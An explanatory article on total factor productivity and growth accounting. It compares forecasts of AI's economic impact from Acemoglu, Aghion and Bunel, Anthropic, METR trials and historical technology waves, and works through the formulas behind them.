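# Total factor productivity and growth accounting in estimates of AI's economic impact

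## What total factor productivity is and how growth accounting measures it

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output an economy gets from each unit of capital and labour combined. When output grows by more than the growth in machines, buildings, software and working hours can explain, economists count the difference as TFP growth. Many forecasts of AI's economic effect are forecasts of how much AI will add to TFP growth. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares several, which range from Daron Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year to 2.10 in the most extreme scenario of Anton Korinek and colleagues, with Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's 0.68 in between. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects much higher predictions from people in the AI industry, including growth of 10 to 15% a year, growth of 30% a year, and an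 economy that doubles annually.

The industry predictions are for GDP, though, while the economists' are for TFP. Some of the predicted gains also stop after six or ten years, so comparing the predictions takes a little algebra.

### Solow's equation

The standard method comes from the American economist Robert Solow. It starts from a production function, which is a rule connecting inputs to output:

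$$Y = A \cdot F(K, L)$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $L$ is hours worked, $g$ is a growth rate, and $A$ is TFP, a number that multiplies whatever the inputs would otherwise produce. For small changes, output growth is the sum of each input's growth, weighted by how strongly output responds to that input, plus the growth of $A$.

The weights are the hard part, because nobody can observe directly how much output would rise if capital alone rose by 1%. Solow read them off people's incomes instead. In a competitive market a firm keeps renting machines until the last one adds just as much to output as it costs, so capital earns its marginal product (what one more unit of it would add). The response of output to capital, in percentage terms, then equals the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Call that share $\alpha$. If the economy also has constant returns to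 scale, meaning that twice the capital and twice the labour yield exactly twice the output, the two weights sum to one and labour's weight is $1-\alpha$. This gives

$$g_Y = \alpha\, g_K + (1-\alpha)\, g_L + g_A$$

Statisticians can measure everything here except $g_A$, which they get by subtraction. Hence its other name, the Solow residual.

Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and hours by 1%, and the capital share is 0.4. Capital contributes 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points and labour 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points, which leaves 0.8 points for TFP. If the capital share were 0.3 instead, TFP would account for 1.1 points. Income shares are also unreliable as weights if firms have enough market power to charge well above cost.

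Labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, grew by 2 points in this example (3 minus 1). Subtracting $g_L$ from both sides of the equation shows where the 2 points came from:

$$g_Y - g_L = \alpha\,(g_K - g_L) + g_A$$

Capital per hour worked grew by 3%. This growth, called capital deepening, contributed 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 percentage points, and TFP contributed the remaining 0.8.

### The measure of ignorance

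Solow applied the method to the United States in a 1957 article, "Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function". He used three yearly series for the private non-farm economy from 1909 to 1949: output per hour, capital per hour, and capital's share of income. He reduced each year's capital stock by the unemployment rate to account for machines left idle in slumps. He then subtracted capital's contribution from each year's growth in output per hour and chained the remainders into an index of $A$.

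Output per hour roughly doubled over the period, from 62.3 cents to 127.5 cents in 1939 prices, while the index of $A$ rose by about 81%. Dividing 127.5 cents by 1.81 gives about 70.5 cents, which is what an hour would have produced with 1949's capital and 1909's technique. Capital therefore explained about 8 of the 65 cents gained, and Solow attributed the remaining seven-eighths to technical change. In logarithms, which are closer to how statisticians add up contributions today, technical change's share is about 83%. Solow used "technical change" to mean anything that shifted the production function, including better-educated workers.

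A year earlier, Abramovitz's *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870* (1956) had reached much the same result with a cruder method. Between the decades 1869–78 and 1944–53, net national product per head roughly quadrupled, while labour and capital per head, weighted by their incomes in the 1920s, rose by only 14%. The productivity of a typical unit of resources must therefore have risen by about 250%. When Abramovitz used weights from the 1870s instead, the growth of inputs rose to 44% and the productivity gain fell to 175%, but productivity still accounted for most of the growth in output per head.

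Economists knew little about why productivity rises, so he described the finding that it accounted for nearly all growth as "some sort of measure of our ignorance" rather than a triumph for technology. He also thought the figure was too high. Conventional statistics missed changes in the quality of labour and left out spending on education, health and research, which raises later output much as a new factory does. Total inputs had also grown enormously, though inputs per head had not, so some of the gain might have come from economies of scale.

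Official statisticians have since acted on part of that complaint. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) adjusts hours for the age, education and sex of the workforce, and counts software and research and development (R&D) as capital. Its accounts for private non-farm business in 2025 look like this:

| Growth in 2025 | Percent or percentage points |
|---|---|
| Output | 2.6 |
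| Capital input | 2.7 |
| Labour input (hours plus composition) | 1.1 |
| **TFP** | **0.8** |
| Labour productivity | 2.2 |
| – from capital per hour | 0.9 |
| – from labour composition | 0.4 |
| – from TFP | 0.8 |

Some of the parts don't add up exactly to the totals, differing by a tenth of a point because of rounding. TFP accounted for a bit over a third of labour productivity growth in 2025 and a bit under half over 1987–2025 (0.9 of 2.0 points a year). Both shares are far below Solow's seven-eighths. Solow studied a different period, but some of the drop must come from counting education, software and research as inputs instead of leaving them in the residual.

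These averages are also the best benchmark for the AI forecasts. US TFP grew by 0.6% a year from 2007 to 2019 and by 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, so adding 0.68 percentage points to annual growth would be a large change by recent standards. An extra 0.07 points would be too small to notice, given that annual growth fell from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025.

### Where AI shows up in the accounts

AI can raise output without raising TFP. *AI and the Economy* (2026), a survey of the economics of AI, illustrates the difference with a curve that relates output to capital. Adding AI as another kind of capital moves the economy along the curve. TFP rises only when the economy uses all its resources better, which shifts the curve up.

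Building data centres adds capital, so it counts as a movement along the curve. The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes computers, structures and software among about 90 types of capital, and weights each by an estimated rental price. That price includes depreciation, so a million dollars of chips that wear out or become obsolete in a few years counts for more capital input than a million dollars of office building. A boom in AI hardware can therefore raise GDP and labour productivity without changing the residual.

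Something like this may be happening in the United States, although the evidence is only suggestive. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, compares the 2010s with the years since 2023 and finds that capital deepening's contribution rose from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, while TFP growth improved only modestly. He warns that the comparison does not establish a cause. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also report a steep rise in data-centre investment and a small effect on aggregate productivity so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI.

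AI raises TFP through how people use it. Suppose a law firm pays for an AI service and drafts its contracts in half the time. The fee is a purchase from another company, so it is subtracted in calculating the law firm's value added, and the chips that run the service count as the other company's capital. If the law firm produces more with the same staff and equipment, and the extra output is worth more than the fee, the difference is a gain in TFP.

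Sytsma suggests that some gains of this kind could appear as labour quality instead, since AI assistants seem to help novices most. That looks doubtful in the official US figures, where labour composition depends on workers' age, education and sex. Using a chatbot changes none of these, so the improvement would go into the residual.

AI is slowest to raise TFP through research. If AI helps scientists and engineers invent things, the research spending is counted as capital right away, but much of the benefit comes later and goes to other firms, which copy or build on the inventions without paying their full value. These spillovers show up as TFP, possibly many years later. Forecasts often leave them out, and this could be their biggest omission, because AI might automate part of research itself.

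### From TFP to GDP

A TFP gain usually raises GDP by more than its own size, because investment follows it. When the economy becomes more productive, each machine earns more, and firms buy machines until the return falls back to its old level. With fixed income shares, the return on capital is $\alpha Y/K$. A constant return therefore means a constant ratio of capital to output, and capital ends up growing exactly as fast as output. Putting $g_K = g_Y$ into Solow's equation gives

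$$g_Y - g_L = \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha}$$

So with hours unchanged, the GDP gain is the TFP gain divided by the labour share. Suppose the capital share is 0.4 and TFP rises by 1%. Output first rises by 1%. Capital then grows by 1% to match, which adds another 0.4% to output. Capital grows by a further 0.4% in response, which adds 0.16%, and so on. These output gains sum to 1%/0.6, or about 1.67%.

In the earlier example, TFP growth of 0.8 points, together with the investment it brings about, supports 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 points of labour productivity growth. The standard split attributed only 0.8 points to TFP because it counts all capital deepening as capital's contribution, whatever caused it. The other 0.67 points of labour productivity growth came from capital growing faster than output (4% against 3%), which cannot continue forever at a constant return on capital.

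Labour productivity growth can also be converted into TFP growth. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had Claude estimate the time saved in 100,000 of its own conversations. Anthropic then applied Hulten's theorem, a rule for combining gains in single activities into an economy-wide gain, and estimated 1.8% a year of extra labour productivity growth over ten years. Multiplying by a labour share of roughly 0.6 gave about 1.1% a year of TFP growth. Comparing Anthropic's 1.8% directly with Acemoglu's 0.07% therefore mixes labour productivity with TFP. Converting Anthropic's figure to TFP narrows the gap, but it is still huge.

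The rule fails when AI changes the demand for capital. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, published as Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, are a good test because both TFP and GDP gains are available for them. The TFP gains below come from the MIT Stone Center, and the GDP gains from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The middle column applies the rule with the scenarios' labour share of 60%.

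| Scenario | TFP gain by 2030 | GDP gain by the rule | GDP gain in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Substantial | 3.1% | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| Extreme | 13.4% | 23% | 32% |

GDP rises by more than the rule predicts in every case, even the extreme one, where unemployment near 12% should reduce output. The most likely reason is that AI mostly replaces workers in the two larger scenarios. When machines take over work from people, capital grows faster than output and labour's share of income falls, and both raise GDP by more than a fixed labour share allows. Because the rule divides the TFP gain by the labour share, a lower share implies a larger GDP gain. The multiplier is 1.67 at a labour share of 0.6 and 5 at a share of 0.2, and it grows without limit as the share approaches zero.

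### Levels and growth rates

Aghion and Bunel's forecast of 0.68 points a year is equivalent to a 6.8% gain over ten years. The extreme scenario's 13.4% gain builds up over six years, so comparing it with theirs requires converting it to an annual rate (about 2.1 points). Anthropic's note loosely describes an increase in labour productivity *growth* "by 1.8%", which taken literally would raise a 2% growth rate to 2.036%. The intended increase is 1.8 percentage points, enough to double the growth rate since 2019.

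A bigger confusion is between a one-time rise in the level of output and a lasting rise in its growth rate. Suppose TFP normally grows by 1% a year and AI adds 0.68 points a year for ten years, while firms adopt it for a fixed set of tasks. Once they have all adopted it, growth returns to 1%, and TFP stays about 7% higher than it would have been. If AI kept adding 0.68 points a year instead, the first ten years would look the same, but the gap would reach about 23% by year thirty and 40% by year fifty.

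Most of the TFP forecasts above describe the first case, and the MIT Stone Center warns that its annual rates do not apply beyond each forecast's horizon. Anthropic's estimate likewise holds AI at its late-2025 abilities for the whole decade and leaves out any effect on innovation. A lasting rise in growth requires AI systems to keep improving, AI to keep taking on more tasks, or research to keep speeding up.

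For this reason, Moll and Imas recommend starting from levels, by asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years, and only then working out the growth rate. To become twice as rich in that time, a country must grow 4.7% a year, more than double the US norm of about 2%. Becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make the country a hundred times as rich as it is now. Moll and Imas consider 4 to 5% a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than anything above 10%, though they grant that standard growth theory doesn't rule out the higher rates.

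## Estimates built up from tasks and workplace experiments

Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 percentage points a year and Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 come from the same formula. The economists start with individual work tasks, such as answering a customer's complaint or writing a report, estimate how much of this work AI will affect and how much it will save, and then add up the savings. The tenfold difference therefore comes entirely from the inputs, most of which trace back to a handful of studies from 2023 and 2024.

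### Hulten's theorem

These estimates add up gains from individual tasks using a result that the American economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose an economy spends 5% of its GDP on drafting documents, and drafting becomes 10% cheaper. Producing the same documents then takes fewer people and machines, which frees resources worth 0.5% of GDP. In an efficient economy, those resources produce just as much value elsewhere, so total output rises by about 0.5%.

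More generally, let $A_i$ be the productivity of activity $i$, and suppose the economy already gets as much output as it can from its labour and capital. A worker then adds the same value everywhere, so moving a few workers between activities changes nothing. This leaves only the direct effect: a 1% rise in $A_i$ yields 1% more of that activity's output, which is worth 1% of its price times its quantity, $p_i y_i$. Dividing by GDP gives

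$$d\ln \text{TFP} = \sum_i s_i\, d\ln A_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{p_i y_i}{\text{GDP}}$$

A forecaster who knows the productivity gain in an activity and that activity's share of GDP can ignore how the rest of the economy adjusts, but only if the change is small.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses four inputs:

1. AI could do, or greatly speed up, tasks that make up 19.9% of GDP.
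2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI in 23% of these tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of GDP.
3. AI cuts the labour cost of these tasks by 27%.
4. Labour makes up 53.5% of their total cost. The rest is capital, which AI doesn't save, so the total cost falls by 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%.

The TFP gain is then 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Cunningham (2025) reports in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* that an earlier draft had 0.71%. That figure is consistent with a labour share of 0.57.

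Acemoglu then lowers the estimate to 0.53%, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Much real work, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough, depends on context and cannot be checked quickly. The estimate would fall by this much if, for example, about a quarter of the affected work were hard and AI saved only a quarter as much on that work as on the rest.

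With a labour share of 0.6, the rule above turns a TFP gain of 0.66% into a GDP gain of 1.1%. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an interview from June 2026, reports Acemoglu's own range for the GDP gain as 1 to 1.5%. The top of that range requires more investment than the rule implies. In the interview, Acemoglu still expected TFP to rise by about 0.55% and about 5% of tasks to be profitably automated.

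### Where the inputs come from

The 19.9% is based on ratings of task exposure by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who used the tasks that O*NET, a US government database, lists for each occupation. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) explains that both people and GPT-4 rated the tasks, and that a task counted as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes without loss of quality. These ratings describe what AI could do, and critics object that actual use looks different.

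The exposure ratings are also hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's third input, a 27% saving on exposed tasks. If AI saves at least half the time on every exposed task, 27% is too low, and a 50% saving would raise the estimate from 0.66% to 1.2%. Either the raters were too optimistic or the savings measured in the experiments are too low.

The 23% comes from Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who studied computer vision, meaning AI that interprets images. They compared the cost of a vision system with the wages it would save, and found that it would pay off for US firms in only 23% of the vision tasks. This figure is probably the weakest of the four inputs. A company that automates visual inspection often has to build and train a system for that one job, whereas a single chatbot subscription covers thousands of tasks. Acemoglu also holds the 23% fixed for a decade in which AI will get cheaper.

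The labour saving comes from experiments with early generative AI:

- Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals writing tasks and let a random half use ChatGPT, which cut the time they took by 40%.
- Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a customer service firm as it gradually gave its staff an AI assistant, and found that they resolved 14% more issues per hour.
- Sida Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a small web server, and those with an AI coding assistant took 55.8% less time.

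Acemoglu averaged the 40% and the 14% to get 27%, leaving out the programming result because the task was so narrow. Strictly, 14% more issues per hour means 12% less time per issue, but using 12% barely changes the average.

### Aghion and Bunel's inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, made a separate estimate from the history of electricity and computers, but they also put new numbers into Acemoglu's formula:

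| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 0.199 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Profitable share | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| Labour saving | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 0.535 | 0.57 | 1.07 |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **10.3** |

Each ratio is modest, but their product is about ten. Aghion and Bunel also tried the lowest and highest values they found in the literature for the first three inputs. This gave a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with Acemoglu's result at the bottom.

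The exposed share makes the most difference to Aghion and Bunel's estimate, and it is hard to defend. Their 60% comes from a study by Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, which looked at the abilities that jobs require instead of going through tasks one by one. It is a share of work, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP is similar as long as exposed tasks aren't concentrated in a few sectors. But exposure varies a great deal between sectors. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) finds that AI could speed up 50 to 80% of tasks in finance, IT and other knowledge-intensive services, but only 10 to 30% in farming, mining and construction. Since finance and IT pay well, the exposed share of GDP might be above 60%.

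The bigger problem is combining a broad measure of exposure with savings from experiments on tasks that suit AI well. If 60% of all work counts as exposed, AI will help only a little with much of it, so an average saving of 40% is too high.

Their profitable share is more plausible. Svanberg and colleagues projected that if computing costs kept falling by about 22% a year, the share of exposed vision tasks that would be profitable to automate would rise from 23% to about half within ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach 80%.

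Aghion and Bunel put the programming experiment back into the estimate of labour savings. They also used a later result from the customer service firm, where the gain grew to about 25% after a few months. Combining Acemoglu's 19.9% with Aghion and Bunel's values for the other three inputs gives 2.3% over ten years, or 0.23 points a year. That seems more defensible on the 2024 evidence than either published figure.

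### Newer evidence on time savings

The models in those experiments are now several generations old, but newer trials haven't always found bigger savings. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed it had sped them up.

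METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten returning developers needed 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 newcomers needed 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

The true savings were probably larger, because the trial lost the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Time records also became unreliable once developers ran several AI agents at once. METR concludes that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025,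 but that the data are very weak evidence of how much more.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalyses the data and tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. The average speedup rises from about 6% to 20%, under assumptions deliberately tilted towards high values. This is still below Acemoglu's 27%, but it applies to experts working on code they know well, for whom AI may be least useful.

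People's own estimates are much higher. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. The survey also asked about value rather than speed, and someone who uses AI to take on more useful projects may double the value of their work without doing any given task twice as fast.

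*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which reports an experiment on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, estimates a much larger aggregate gain of 20%. It projects that better models will raise productivity on affected tasks by an average of 175% over the decade, and multiplies this by 19.9% exposure and a 57% labour share.

But Acemoglu's formula uses the share of labour cost saved, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who produces 175% more per hour saves 64% of the time, which gives a result of 7.2%. Using logarithms, as Hulten's theorem does, gives 11.5%. The calculation also leaves out profitability, and including Acemoglu's 23% factor for it would lower these results to 1.7% and 2.6%.

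Anthropic had Claude estimate the time saved in its own conversations and also found large savings, about 80% on a typical task. On 1,000 software tasks with known completion times, Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the true times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. A bigger worry than Claude's accuracy is that the conversations don't show how long people spend checking and fixing the output afterwards. People also bring Claude the tasks they expect it to be good at.

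*The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) compares Anthropic's inputs with Acemoglu's and attributes nearly all of the sixteenfold gap between their estimates to the savings per task. This overstates the effect of those savings, because Anthropic also leaves out Acemoglu's profitability filter, reasoning that people who use Claude must already find it worthwhile. Removing that 23% filter multiplies Acemoglu's estimate by more than four, so all the other differences together account for slightly less than a factor of four.

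Anthropic (2026) lowered the company's earlier estimate of the gain in labour productivity from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points a year by allowing for tasks at which Claude fails. Multiplying the new figure by a labour share of 0.6 gives about 0.6 points of TFP growth, close to Aghion and Bunel's 0.68. The agreement is partly coincidental, since Anthropic assumes much larger savings on a much smaller share of work.

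### The OECD, banks and consultancies

Other well-known forecasts measure different things, so they are hard to compare with these. The figures below come from Filippucci and colleagues, Cunningham's collection of forecasts, and Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI*.

| Forecast | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OECD (2024) | 0.25–0.6 points a year | US TFP growth over ten years |
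| OECD (2025) | 0.4–1.3 points a year | US and UK labour productivity growth over ten years |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | Just under 1.5 points a year | US labour productivity growth in the ten years after widespread adoption |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 7% | Rise in the level of world GDP over ten years |
| McKinsey (2023) | 0.1–0.6 points a year | Labour productivity growth from generative AI |
| McKinsey (2023) | $17.1–25.6 trillion a year | Potential yearly value of all uses of AI |

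Goldman Sachs's estimate of a 1.5 percentage point increase in annual labor productivity growth would be equivalent to about 0.9 points of TFP growth, and it applies to the ten years after most businesses have adopted AI. McKinsey estimates the value AI could add each year, in trillions of dollars, but not how quickly the economy would reach that level.

The OECD economists adapt Acemoglu's method in two ways that raise the result. They replace the profitable share with a forecast of adoption, based on how quickly earlier technologies spread, and expect 30 to 60% of US firms to use AI in their core business by 2034. They also assume that a worker who finishes 30% sooner frees up the desk and computer as well, so they count the whole 30% as a TFP gain instead of multiplying it by the labour share. This nearly doubles the effect. The assumption is reasonable if the office can take on more work,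 but less so if the computer sits idle. For Italy and Japan, which have fewer knowledge-intensive services and slower adoption, the OECD's range is 0.2 to 0.8 points of labour productivity.

Several low forecasts rely on the same computer vision study, so their agreement with Acemoglu is weak evidence that he is right. According to Cunningham, the International Monetary Fund's estimate for Europe (about 1% over five years) uses Acemoglu's figures for exposure, profitability and savings. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, which forecasts a 1.5% gain by 2035, also uses the 23% profitability figure.

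### When the gains are large

Hulten's theorem treats each activity's share of GDP as fixed. But if AI makes one kind of work much cheaper, people may spend less on it and more on everything else, so further improvements to it matter less. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

Take an economy where labour is the only input and can move freely between tasks. AI multiplies productivity by $A$ in tasks with an initial share $s$ of GDP. If $\sigma$ is the same between all tasks, output changes by the factor

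$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left[s\,A^{\sigma-1} + (1-s)\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

As $\sigma$ approaches one, this becomes $A^s$, the theorem's result when shares stay fixed. The table compares this case with an elasticity of 0.5, at which tasks are complements, for an affected share of 20%. In the last column, workers have to stay in their old tasks.

| Productivity in affected tasks | Output gain by the theorem | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay |
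|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 14.9% | 12.8% | 11.1% |
| Rises tenfold | 58% | 34% | 22% |
| Rises without limit | No limit | 56% | 25% |

Even infinite productivity in a fifth of the economy raises output by only 56%, because the other four-fifths still needs people. A law firm with instant, free drafting still has to meet its clients and wait for court dates. If tasks were good substitutes, the theorem would instead underestimate the gain. With an elasticity of 2, doubling productivity in that fifth raises output by 20%.

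None of this changes Acemoglu's estimate much. A cost saving of 14.4% on 4.6% of GDP gives 0.72% with logarithms and fixed shares, and 0.69% with an elasticity of 0.5. His 0.66% is slightly lower because he multiplies by the share of cost saved instead of the logarithmic change in cost. Adhikari points out that this shortcut seriously underestimates the gains from large speedups. A tenfold speedup saves 90% of the time, so on a fifth of the economy the shortcut gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, less than any of the tenfold results in the table.

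The theorem also requires an efficient economy, in which the people whose time AI saves find equally valuable work. If they spend a year unemployed, part of the gain disappears for that year.

### What Acemoglu leaves out

The strongest criticism of Acemoglu is that his formula counts AI taking over tasks from people and helping people with their tasks, but leaves out three other ways AI could raise productivity.

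One effect Acemoglu leaves out of his estimate is deeper automation, where AI improves work that machines already do, such as stock control or computer security. He leaves it out because generative AI, in his view, affects quite different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. This is plausible for factory robots but less convincing for software, which AI can write and improve, and which already runs a large part of the economy.

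He also leaves out new tasks, meaning goods and services that didn't exist before, because he thinks the industry is more interested in automation than in creating useful new work, and that some new tasks will be harmful, such as manipulating people online. He still considers new tasks important. In his interview with Lichtenberg, he called AI that lets workers do new things the real path to complementing people, and gave podcasts as an example of a new product that greatly expanded demand for news. The omission therefore depends on his prediction of what companies will build, which task ratings can't test because they cover only existing tasks.

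The third omission is AI's effect on scientific research. Acemoglu accepts that AI could transform research, but in 2024 he thought large effects unlikely within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also leave it out, and say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound. They add that although AI can propose millions of new materials, someone still has to make and test them.

Acemoglu agrees that his conclusion depends on how capable AI becomes. He told Lichtenberg that very large gains from automation would take "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can), which he doubted was near. Someone who expects AGI within the decade should therefore reject his inputs, starting with the 4.6%, and can't rely on Hulten's theorem to calculate the result.

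## Estimates from past technologies and national accounts

Economists can use past technologies to forecast AI's effect without rating tasks one by one. When factories electrified, much of the gain came from products and ways of working that nobody could have listed in advance, and Acemoglu's formula leaves out such gains. Growth rates from the period include them, but also include the effects of everything else that influenced growth at the time.

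### Electricity, computers and steam

Aghion and Bunel compare labour productivity growth during two earlier waves of technology with growth just before them:

| Wave | Before | During | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–1932) | 1.4% (1933–1938) | 1.3 points |
| Information technology in the US | 1.4% (1984–1995) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–2017) | 0.8 points |

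If AI matches either of these waves, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the decade. Multiplying by a labour share of 0.6 gives roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points of TFP growth, which is close to Aghion and Bunel's task-based estimate of 0.68 points. Both earlier waves ended, and they expect AI's boost to end too once the whole economy has adopted it.

Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, and the usual explanation is that factories first had to change their layout. A mill's machines drew power from one long rotating shaft and had to stand beside it. Mills kept this arrangement when they replaced the water wheel with a steam engine, and later with a dynamo. In the 1910s electric motors became small enough to put one in each machine. Owners could then scrap the shaft, arrange the machines in the order of the work and build assembly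 lines. If companies must reorganise as thoroughly to benefit from AI, one would expect a delay in its productivity gains too.

The length of the delay is much harder to predict. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, and conclude that the gains should arrive in the next few years. Counting from 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, would put the gains in the 2040s.

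The size of the gain is also uncertain. The analogy attributes the whole rise in growth to electricity, although Europe was then rebuilding after the First World War. Aghion and Bunel leave out 1914 to 1920 for this reason, but the rebuilding continued after 1920. They also warn that a few large technology firms may have held back growth after 2005 by discouraging new competitors, and these firms have dominated AI from the start.

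A forecast based on steam would be far lower. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) splits a technology's contribution to labour productivity into two parts. The production effect is TFP growth in the industries that make the technology, multiplied by their share of the economy. The use effect is growth in the technology's capital per hour worked, multiplied by the share of income that this capital earns. For steam between 1760 and 1800, the two effects add up to 0.2% × 3 + 0.1% × 4, or 0.01 percentage points a year.

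| Technology | Production share | Income share | Contribution, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, 1760–1800 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Steam, 1830–1860 | 3.4% | 0.85% | 0.29 |
| US information technology, 1973–1995 | 1.4% | 3.3% | 0.67 |
| US software, 2017–2024 | 6.3% | 6.9% | 1.0 |

Steam engines improved quickly, but for decades the economy had too few of them for the improvements to matter. AI starts from a much better position because it improves software, which is already a large industry.

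### The computer paradox and the J-curve

In 1987 Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This was partly because spending on computers was still fairly small and US statisticians didn't count software as investment until 1999. According to the later estimate in the table, information technology was adding about two-thirds of a percentage point a year to growth at the time, so the paradox also arose partly because other sources of growth had weakened.

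Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offered another explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm of 100 people produces 100 units a year, and then ten of them spend a year reorganising its work around AI. Output falls to 90 with no change in hours, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten people produced a better way of working, but statisticians don't count that as output. The next year all 100 return to production and the new process adds 3 units, so output is 103. Measured productivity rises by 14% that year, to 3% above its starting level. But if 3 units a year is a normal return on the work that went into the new process, true TFP never changed.

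For a whole economy, let $s_I$ be uncounted investment as a share of output and $s_U$ the share of income that uncounted capital earns. The error in TFP growth is then roughly

$$g_A^{\text{true}} - g_A^{\text{measured}} \approx s_I\,(g_I - g_Y) - s_U\,(g_U - g_X)$$

where $g_I$ is the growth of uncounted investment, $g_U$ the growth of the capital it builds up, $g_Y$ the growth of measured output and $g_X$ the growth of measured inputs. Suppose uncounted investment is 2% of output and grows by 40% a year, while the capital earns 1% of income and grows by 20%. With output growing by 2% and inputs by 1.5%, official TFP growth is about 0.6 points too low. Later, investment slows to the pace of output and the first term disappears. The stock of capital is still growing, so official TFP growth is then too high.

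Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the intangible capital that went with computers and software would have made US TFP 15.9% higher than the official level at the end of 2017. They inferred the amount of this capital from stock prices, since investors valued firms with a lot of computer capital at far more than the computers had cost. This method can overstate intangible capital, because investors also pay more for firms with little competition and sometimes pay too much.

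The J-curve makes AI's effect hard to test, since weak productivity growth can mean either that AI isn't raising productivity or that firms are still investing in it. Bontadini and colleagues expect a shallower dip in productivity than with earlier technologies, because AI reaches people as an update to software they already have. Firms therefore get the tool sooner, though they may take just as long to reorganise their work around it.

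### Software's contribution to US growth

Bontadini and colleagues think AI is already visible in the statistics. US labour productivity grew by 2.0% a year from 2017 to 2024, and they attribute half of this to software:

- **Production:** TFP in the software industries grew by 5.6% a year, which added nearly 0.4 points.
- **Use:** software capital per hour grew by almost 10% a year, which added about 0.67 points. Software here includes research and development on software.

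The two effects together contributed 0.4 points a year from 2012 to 2017. Software therefore also accounts for about half of the 1.2-point rise in labour productivity growth between the two periods.

Bontadini and colleagues treat all software as a stand-in for AI, and acknowledge that it would take more research to establish how much of this growth is due to AI. Generative AI can hardly account for the 0.4 points from before 2017, so it can explain at most the other 0.6, unless the contribution of older software would otherwise have shrunk. Even 0.6 is too high, because ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and five of the seven years of growth came before most businesses had used anything like it. US statisticians also began adjusting the price of cloud computing for quality from 2016, which could account for some of the increase by raising measured TFP growth in the software industries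 just as the second period began.

The gains are also concentrated. About a third of the use effect comes from software companies using software. With the production effect included, more than half of software's total contribution arises in industries that make up 6% of the business economy. The gains look more like the result of a very productive software industry than of a technology transforming ordinary firms.

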